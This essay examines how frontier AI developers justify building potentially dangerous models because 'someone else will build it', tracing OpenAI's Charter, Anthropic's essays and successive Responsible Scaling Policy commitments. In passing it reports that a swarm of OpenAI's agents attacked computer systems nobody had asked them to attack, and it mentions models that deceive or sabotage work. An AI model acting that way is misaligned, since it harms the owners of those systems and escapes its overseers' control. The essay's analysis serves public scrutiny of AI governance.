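# How AI developers decide what they control and what is inevitable

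## What "someone else will build it" claims

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models also warn that such models could cause a catastrophe. Their leaders tend to justify carrying on by saying that if their own company stopped, someone else would build the technology anyway. They treat some things as the company's choice and others as given, including rivals' plans, foreign governments' policies, the supply of computer chips and the law. Whether the justification is a good one depends largely on which things the company actually controls.

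Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually complete version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor, since it requires little beyond data and computation. He also wrote that if any one company held back, its competitors would build the technology "nearly as fast". If all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or under a law, he expected authoritarian countries to carry on and saw no way to persuade them to stop. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published the same month and uses to shape its models' values and behaviour, describes the company's work on a technology it considers dangerous as "a calculated bet". It argues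 that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the front than to leave that position to others who focus on it less.

### Who builds these models, and what they need

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Journalists often call such a company a "frontier lab", as Huamani (2026) does in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. The number of frontier developers depends on how close to that level a company must be. In an interview with ChinaTalk after the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases of early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company that could make frontier or near-frontier models. Salib (2026), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, put the frontier market at three players, "maybe three and a half". Borretti (2026) counted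 two in *On Inevitability*, an essay against the "someone else will build it" argument. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) gives a longer list from a White House meeting on frontier safety in September 2026, naming Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, along with the chip designer Nvidia.

The number of developers matters because another developer has to replace the one that leaves. If one of only two companies leaves the field, whether the technology gets built depends on the other.

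To train a frontier model, a company needs computing power, or compute, which mostly means specialised chips in data centres and the electricity to run them. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic called compute "the most important ingredient". The company also needs methods, data and people who know how to do the work. Borretti observes that there are so few of these people that they keep moving between Google's DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He puts the cost of a small step forward at hundreds of billions of dollars. Salib adds that the expense lies in the training, while answering a user's question afterwards is cheap. Finally, the company needs legal permission to build and sell the model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the US government became a gatekeeper in April 2026, after Anthropic revealed how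 well its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws.

Of these inputs, methods are much easier for a competitor to get than chips. Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. An article in Lawfare uses this case to argue that when a leader speeds up, its competitors often do too. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the race could not continue at anything like its current pace if nobody in the world could get large stocks of chips and the energy to run them. Krueger also said that one of the motives that keep the companies going, besides money, is "If we don't do it, somebody else will".

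### Four claims in one sentence

"Someone else will build it" can mean at least four things:

1. Somebody will build the technology eventually.
2. Somebody will build it soon, whatever anyone now decides.
3. If one company left the field, others would do the same work with little delay.
4. Whoever took that company's place would handle the technology worse.

The claims about "eventually" and "soon" are both inevitability claims, under which the technology arrives no matter what any one actor, or everyone together, decides. The claim about one company leaving is narrower. It is a replaceability claim, and it doesn't cover what would happen if all the companies stopped.

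Someone else may eventually build a model even if one company's decision to stop makes a large difference. Suppose that only one company owns a data centre large enough to train a certain kind of model. Its nearest follower is a public research institute that tests everything more strictly and would need fifteen years to raise the money for its own data centre. If the company stops, the model will still be trained, but fifteen years later and by a more careful developer.

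Borretti thinks that most talk of inevitability slides from "eventually" to "soon", and compares this to reasoning that because you will die some day, you may as well die today. Borretti suggests attaching a number of years to the claim, as in "5-inevitable" or "10-inevitable", so that people have to defend the figure. Borretti denies that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable on any such short horizon, because so few companies and people can advance the frontier, and doing so is enormously expensive.

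This is a decent argument against the claim that AI will arrive soon whatever everyone decides, since it means a small number of decisions would be enough to stop it. It doesn't show that anyone will make those decisions. It also doesn't weaken the replaceability claim, and may even support it. Two companies that use the same methods, and whose staff move between them, are close substitutes, so one company's exit might change little.

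Replaceability alone also doesn't give a company a reason to build. If others would do exactly the same work at the same time, the company changes nothing by leaving or staying. To have a positive reason to build, a developer must add that its replacement would be worse, as Askell and colleagues do. But then the company can't be replaceable in every respect. It has to believe that its rivals would match its models' capabilities but take less care with them. Any frontier developer can believe this about the others, but they can't all be right. The claim that "someone else will build it" also leaves out how long the delay would be and how much worse the replacement would be.

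### What it means to treat something as fixed

A person making a decision compares options, and treats something as fixed if they assume it will be the same under every option. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella treats the weather as fixed, because their choice doesn't affect whether it rains.

Whether a developer can control an outcome is a separate question from whether it can predict that outcome. The weather is uncertain, but nobody can control it. A company may be able to predict with great confidence that it will train a larger model next year because it knows its own plans, and the decision is still within its control. Forecasts of AI progress are usually based partly on what the companies intend to do, so they are easy to misread as evidence that the progress is outside those companies' control.

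It also matters who is deciding. In arguments about AI three levels of control come up again and again:

- What one company can change alone: which models it trains, how long it tests them, when it releases them, whom it lets in to check.
- What companies can change together: common safety standards, or shared limits on how quickly they raise capabilities.
- What needs governments: rules for companies that would rather not join, export controls on chips, agreements between states.

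In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) set out a plan with nearly the same structure. First, each company would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Huamani reports that OpenAI has too. Next, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

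Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so it is unclear what AI companies can do together without government involvement. Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support. A 2026 article in Lawfare argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages frontier developers from working together on safety. Companies that are willing to slow down together might therefore still want government permission first.

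"Someone else will build it" can be used at each of these levels. A company points to its rivals. In his January essay, Amodei pointed beyond the companies to authoritarian states. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the argument on behalf of a government in September 2026, saying the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In each case, the speaker treats the conduct of those outside the deciding group as fixed. Once the group includes everyone who could build the technology, the only claim left is that its members could not reach an agreement or could not trust each other to keep it. That claim depends on bargaining and inspection, and evidence about transistors or training methods doesn't settle it.

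What developers treat as fixed can also change within months. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had limited themselves to modest requests such as transparency laws and chip export controls because these "felt like all that was possible", and that the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable. The January essay had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", though it allowed for a slight one if democracies denied chips to their adversaries. By September Amodei was calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. These reasons strengthen the case for wanting a slowdown without showing that rivals had become easier to persuade,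 so the earlier limit may have been partly a judgement about what was worth attempting.

### A rival's release date

Suppose company A plans to release a model in June but finds a fault that would take three months to repair. Company B will release a comparable model in July. If A decides alone, it chooses between a faulty release in June and a sound one in September, and B releases in July either way. If A waits, it loses customers to B, and the public still gets B's model in July with whatever faults it has.

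If A and B decide together, they could both wait until October and make repairs. B's date is then part of the decision, even though B's engineers, chips and model haven't changed. A and B still can't change the date of a company C outside the agreement, and doing so may take a government.

Even for A alone, B's date may not be quite fixed. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built a mathematical model of companies racing to develop AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company in their model that convincingly commits to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down as well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, and finds that racing can persist even when safety work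 advances almost as fast as the firms can go. Both models describe idealised firms and can't tell us how B would really respond, but they suggest that A should ask whether B's date would change before writing July into every row.

A and B face a collective action problem: both would gain from joint restraint, but each has reason not to hold back alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and taking part gives them a chance of winning. But a developer who claims to be caught in a collective action problem accepts that the outcome would be different if everyone held back, which is nearly the opposite of saying it is inevitable.

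Companies can make two kinds of commitment. A unilateral commitment, such as Anthropic's promise to take in embedded evaluators, binds a company whatever its competitors do. A competitor-contingent commitment binds it only if its competitors meet some condition, such as doing the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the company expects to hold back, or stop for a time, once its closest competitors have done the same and outsiders can check that they have. This is weaker than a promise, but it depends on competitors in the same way. Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone was that a pause by one company would change who is in front and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

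A company that makes a conditional promise of this sort no longer treats its rival's conduct as fixed, and gives the rival a reason to change. But two companies that each promise to pause once the other has paused can both keep their word and go on training indefinitely, and if neither can inspect the other's data centres, neither will know when its condition has been met. Anthropic itself considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos, and adds that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

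## The case for building because AI is coming anyway

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the fifty or so best people in the field. Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-like pay. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from public records. By the end of the year, Altman, Musk and several others had founded OpenAI.

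Altman assumed that somebody would develop AI, but treated who would do it first and who would own the result as open questions. The worry about Google seems to have been partly about power. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had hoped OpenAI would counter Google's dominance of AI.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI adopted a fuller version of the argument in its 2018 Charter. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society, because advocating for good policy and safety alone would not be enough. It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else reach a good outcome.

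OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So it promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

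This clause addresses an obvious problem with joining a race, which is that it adds another competitor. But OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause, and the clause would be easy to avoid. It applies only if OpenAI judges that the other project is close to AGI, is ahead of OpenAI, and has the right values. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. Even if OpenAI believed this about Anthropic, it could reply that it was just as close, or that it didn't trust Anthropic's values.

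The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain lists it among the commitments that survived the company's restructuring. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is looser than the clause, since the companies could solve a problem together and then go back to competing.

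### Anthropic's version

Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said they had felt that OpenAI's leaders weren't serious enough about building the technology well.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) bases its forecast on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation and data. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and Anthropic expected roughly a thousandfold increase over the next five years. It called rapid progress "a predictable consequence" of this growth, but acknowledged that progress might slow or halt. Anthropic said it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but felt it had to prepare for what it expected.

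The thousandfold figure depends partly on companies' choices, because it extrapolates trends in their spending as well as in the cost of computation. Some of the people who identified the trend also helped to continue it. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked out scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, partly because of those results.

### The argument in five premises

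With Amodei's later essays added, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. **Someone will build powerful AI before long, whatever any one company decides.** This treats the methods, the money, the growth of computing power and rivals' intention to build as fixed.
2. **How developers build AI makes a large difference to how dangerous it is.** This treats very little as fixed, and gives a developer something to choose.
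3. **Our company will take more care than whoever would otherwise be in its place.** This treats rivals' own level of caution as fixed, at least to begin with.
4. **A careful company at the front can make other companies' models safer too.** This treats it as fixed that outsiders would have less influence, but assumes that rivals' safety practices can change.
5. **The speed and competition that our company adds do less harm than its care and influence do good.** This treats rivals' speed as nearly fixed, because the trade gets worse the more they hurry in response.

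If all five are true, a careful company should build, and should stay at or near the front.

The argument assumes that rivals won't give up building but will change how they build. Both can be true, because copying another company's test for dangerous knowledge of biology might take a few engineers, while a company that left the frontier could lose most of its business. But if so, a careful company should expect to have a lot of influence over cheap safety practices and much less over the speed of development.

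### Why the company has to be at the front

In 2023, Anthropic's main reason for building large models was safety research. It thought that many of the most serious safety problems might only arise in models close to human level, and that some safety methods only work on large models. One example is constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how such methods hold up as models grow. Anthropic expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models would produce convincing evidence of the danger. Paying for access to another developer's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers need to look inside models and retrain them.

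In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that calls to slow down in 2023 had made little sense to him, since the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to learn about the risks of later models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

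This is a good reason for safety researchers to work on strong models, but a much weaker reason to make stronger ones quickly. If there is a lot to learn from current models, researchers could spend years studying them. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk. It's also less clear than it was in 2023 that the researchers must belong to a company that trains frontier models. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are mainly there to check the company's practices, but their presence shows that a developer can let outsiders in if it wants to.

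Another claimed benefit is influence on the law. OpenAI's founders had this in mind before the company existed. In a June 2015 email, published by Internal Tech Emails as *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman suggested waiting until the new lab was under way before releasing a letter on regulation, and Musk agreed. Altman could then present the letter as coming from people who were building AI and had been considering "what sort of constraints the world needs".

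Anthropic can point to some influence on regulation. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In a review of its own record, Anthropic (2026) said that companies' voluntary frameworks, including its own, had helped inform these rules. But in January 2026 Amodei complained that US policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and judicious regulation, and blamed the amount of money at stake. Being at the frontier seems to have helped Anthropic much more in shaping rules that legislators were already willing to pass than in persuading them to pass others.

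### The race to the top

The most ambitious claim is that a careful company can change its competitors. In *Anthropic*, his public notes on *Core views*, the researcher Andy Matuschak asked why other labs would take any notice of the safety work Anthropic published. He thought the company hadn't explained this. He also complained that it hadn't discussed the enormous incentives to speed up that its founders, funders and staff would all face.

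Amodei gave a more detailed answer in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic pursues a race to the top by trying to show that responsible practices are possible and relying on something like market pressure to spread them, not by rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match them. Publishing detailed risk analyses helps the public oversee the industry.

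When a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is plausible because so few people can do frontier research, and losing several of them over the same issue would worry any employer, even one whose managers don't care about safety. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence and doesn't name the practices or the rivals, so outsiders can't check how often it works. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason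 to praise X whether or not it mattered to them. The rival may then get a false impression of how much X matters for recruiting.

The part about customers has better outside support. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reports that Anthropic's focus on safety helped it win large companies as customers, because many of its safety measures also made its models more reliable and controllable. Competitors have a commercial reason to copy such measures, but less reason to copy precautions that protect the public without benefiting customers.

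### Leading and speeding up

Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in this strategy. The race to the top works better for the leading company because it can pull others along with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. He thinks Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly, and says it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a training delay in the essay.

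Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is in two races, one on safety and one on capabilities, and draws its competitors into both. He considers Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so he doesn't think getting everyone to adopt them is worth the extra speed. Amodei believes careful work can make the risks very small, and if he's right, the trade looks much better. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's strategy is about how hard the safety problem is, which evidence about competitors can't settle.

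Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it's possible to build it safely. The benefits and the possibility of building AI safely are reasons not to want a pause, but they don't show that one is infeasible. The concern about authoritarian states is mainly an objection to a pause that they don't join. He argues only in his January essay that nobody could get them to join, because the technology is so valuable and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement.

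He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. In *Core views*, Anthropic had said it would then gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could work together to prevent the development of dangerous AI. That plan only makes sense if the world can prevent it. So even Anthropic doesn't seem to treat powerful AI as inevitable under all conditions, though it expects development to continue unless the evidence of danger becomes overwhelming.

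### Have competitors copied safety practices?

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, confirms that Anthropic was first. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say many of them modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

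Anthropic probably influenced what the others wrote, given the order of events and the resemblance between the documents. It is harder to say whether they would have written anything without Anthropic, because governments were also pressing for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. Those that published afterward may have done so because of that promise, while taking some of the contents from Anthropic's example.

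Anthropic also says that some companies have built classifiers "in a similar vein" to its own to block help with biological weapons. These are separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The evidence that Anthropic influenced other companies is weaker here, because companies whose models had similar capabilities in biology faced the same danger and might have built the same defence without Anthropic's example.

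The newest example is embedded evaluators, which OpenAI adopted after Anthropic did. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, advocated similar steps. But after the attacks by its own agents, OpenAI had strong reasons to invite outsiders in even if Anthropic had not gone first.

Amodei told his CFR audience that Anthropic also sometimes follows its competitors. The company has since promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if there's strong evidence that they work better and they cost about the same. Williams and Freund welcome this, but worry that other companies could also copy Anthropic when it weakens a commitment, as it did in February 2026.

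Many good practices haven't spread among AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks against a set of criteria and found that the companies could improve substantially just by adopting what their peers already do. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. If competition reliably pushed companies to match the best practice, these gaps should be smaller two years after the first framework. One possible explanation is that companies with less capable models face less pressure to produce thorough documents.

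There is also little sign that anyone copies restraint on speed. Amodei says Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months in 2022, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway. This is an imperfect test, because competitors can't copy restraint they don't know about. But economic theory gives some reason to expect that they wouldn't copy public restraint either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates, but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner and improves its odds of winning. The paper predicts that the White House accord will not slow the race. The signatories accepted safety controls and audits, which can lower the risk, but each can still choose how much of its computing power to use for making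 models more capable.

### What other developers give as their reasons

Some frontier developers rely on inevitability less than others. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has for years described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 letter that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, and contrasted this with companies that would direct the technology centrally. Both are mainly arguments that AI will be good for people. That reason for building AI would apply even if nobody else were going to build it, so showing that rivals could be stopped wouldn't undermine it.

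Musk's reasoning is closer to Altman's. He distrusted Google, so he helped found OpenAI as a competitor, then left a few years later. In 2023 he started a competitor to OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI), while still warning about AI's dangers. Hagy (2023) reports that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that each was racing to build a superintelligence that would serve human interests.

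### Each safer company is another competitor

This history suggests an objection to the argument. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted to do better than OpenAI, and Musk wanted to do better than both. Each new company gave the existing ones another rival to worry about. Since any developer can believe that it is the careful one, the same argument can justify founding a fourth or fifth company.

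To make the world safer by joining, a newcomer has to lower the other developers' risk by enough to offset the risk it adds, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose three developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 11.5%. If a more careful company joins with a 2% chance, and the others carry on as before, the total rises to about 13.3%. Now suppose the newcomer's example brings each of the others down to 3%. The total falls to about 10.6%, so joining was worthwhile. But if the added competition also makes the others hurry, raising their risk to 3.5% each, the total is about 11.9%, slightly higher than it was without the newcomer.

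So a company that is safer than its competitors reduces the overall risk from AI only if it displaces a worse developer or makes the others safer by enough to outweigh speeding them up. Amodei accepts this standard, since he argues that Anthropic can make that risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He cites the company's record, including the practices that others adopted and the revenue it gave up. He told CFR that the years since he left OpenAI had been almost "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. Comparing the companies can show which behaved better, but not how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, because each has been pushing the other to move faster.

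OpenAI's leaders could reply differently, that an extra competitor is partly a safeguard. In his statement of principles, Altman warns of a small handful of companies controlling superintelligence and says he would much rather see power spread widely. This fits the 2015 email, in which the problem was Google getting there first. The argument is weaker for accidents and loss of control, because each additional developer could also cause them.

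Anthropic also used to defend itself by saying it was careful not to push the field forward. In *Core views*, it said that it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, and that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would only release "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier, and according to the charge it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

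By November 2026 Amodei was arguing that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, but in a footnote he allows for the older approach of staying slightly behind. A company a few months behind the leader could still study strong models, publish its safety research and recruit people who care about it, and it would speed up the race less. Whether Anthropic needs to lead depends on how much influence it would lose by following, and Amodei says only that the race to the top "doesn't work quite as powerfully" from that position.

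## Safety promises that depend on what competitors do

Most frontier developers now publish a policy on the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Each company has to decide which precautions to promise unilaterally and which to make depend on what competitors do. Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and has since substantially changed which of its promises are unilateral.

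### The promise to pause

Version 1.0 dealt with catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. The policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach the next level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

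In a footnote, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis of the wording across versions. Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up its models so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help stop it. A competitor that merely had weaker safeguards wouldn't have qualified.

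The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". But it widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other developer, not just a bad actor, passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. If Anthropic did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

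So the promise to pause had depended on competitors since at least October 2024, though many people seem to have missed this. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, acknowledged in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But he admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it couldn't back out later. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic more, because they think it gave people that impression and then failed to correct it.

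Anthropic could also make its promise easier to keep, whatever competitors did, by changing what its safeguards had to achieve. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, employees with the skill and access to steal a model. It argued that the dangers at that level didn't call for such protection, which may well have been right.

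### From promises to recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, is a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to achieve its plans whatever other developers do. The recommendations describe what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says of them, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

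Williams and Freund point out that the new policy changes Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. Under the new one, it starts with a lower level and only promises to raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

This matters when Anthropic can't tell how good a competitor's security is. The old policy would have required Anthropic to keep its safeguards high in that case, because the company would have had no grounds for using the exception. The new policy doesn't require Anthropic to raise them, because the company has no grounds for believing that others have raised theirs. Companies often know little about each other's safeguards, so what a policy requires by default could matter more than the exact wording of its conditions.

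Anthropic sets out the division in a three-column table in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The shortened table below covers two of the policy's thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **New kinds of chemical or biological weapon.** A well-funded team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. | Apply protections at least as strong as the current ones to more kinds of use. Identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detection and response. | Make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. This probably requires security at about RAND Level 4. |
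| **Automated research.** AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress. | Fund ambitious security research. Log all critical development work and use AI to look for threats in the logs. Test models for misalignment. Get better than outside testers at finding ways around safeguards. Publish the results, with outside review. | Make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, and no insider, even the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. This also probably requires about RAND Level 4. |

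RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of AI companies on a five-level scale. The grades mostly measure how well a company protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Level 4 is meant to protect against theft by states.

For weapons, the two columns differ mainly in who the safeguards have to stop. Anthropic's current protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, and rewards for outsiders who find ways past the safeguards. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop individuals and small teams. The industry-wide recommendation also covers well-funded teams, which might steal the weights or find a reliable way around the classifiers. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to reach roughly Level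 4 security itself as part of the next ASL. Anthropic now only recommends that level, but it hasn't lowered any of the safeguards it already had.

Elsewhere in the table, Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation by itself for known weapons and for models that could sabotage important work, though it won't guarantee either. It makes no such prediction for the two thresholds above. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

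The threshold for automated research is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic counts AI progress as dramatically faster if it sees or expects the usual pace to double, AI's own contribution could plausibly explain the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled when developers make that gain in one year.

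Many of Anthropic's own plans come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". It does seem to be working on them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers in October, almost three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined.

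### When the conditional promises bind

The policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

Anthropic counts as being in the lead if it has developed such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

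**If all its competitors are careful**, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and will delay its own models until it can. This promise applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

If a competitor has a safeguard that works much better than Anthropic's and costs about the same, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. This promise can apply to less capable models too, but it doesn't necessarily require Anthropic to delay anything.

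Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover the situation it seems most worried about, in which a competitor is close behind and either has weak safeguards or won't show what safeguards it has. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead then, so the first promise doesn't apply. It also can't say that all its competitors are careful, so the second doesn't apply either. One careless developer near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from both promises, even if every other developer has excellent safeguards.

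The appendix stopped being hypothetical in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Early that month, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On November 9, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold by itself, though the company was unsure. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

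It was already unclear in the summer whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it by then.

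It's unclear whether either promise to delay now binds Anthropic. A trend can meet the threshold, but the appendix applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a particular kind of model. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Even if it expects such a model soon, it would have trouble showing that OpenAI and Google won't also have one, or that every competitor close to having one has contained the risk. Neither condition seems to be met, but outsiders can't see Anthropic's evidence.

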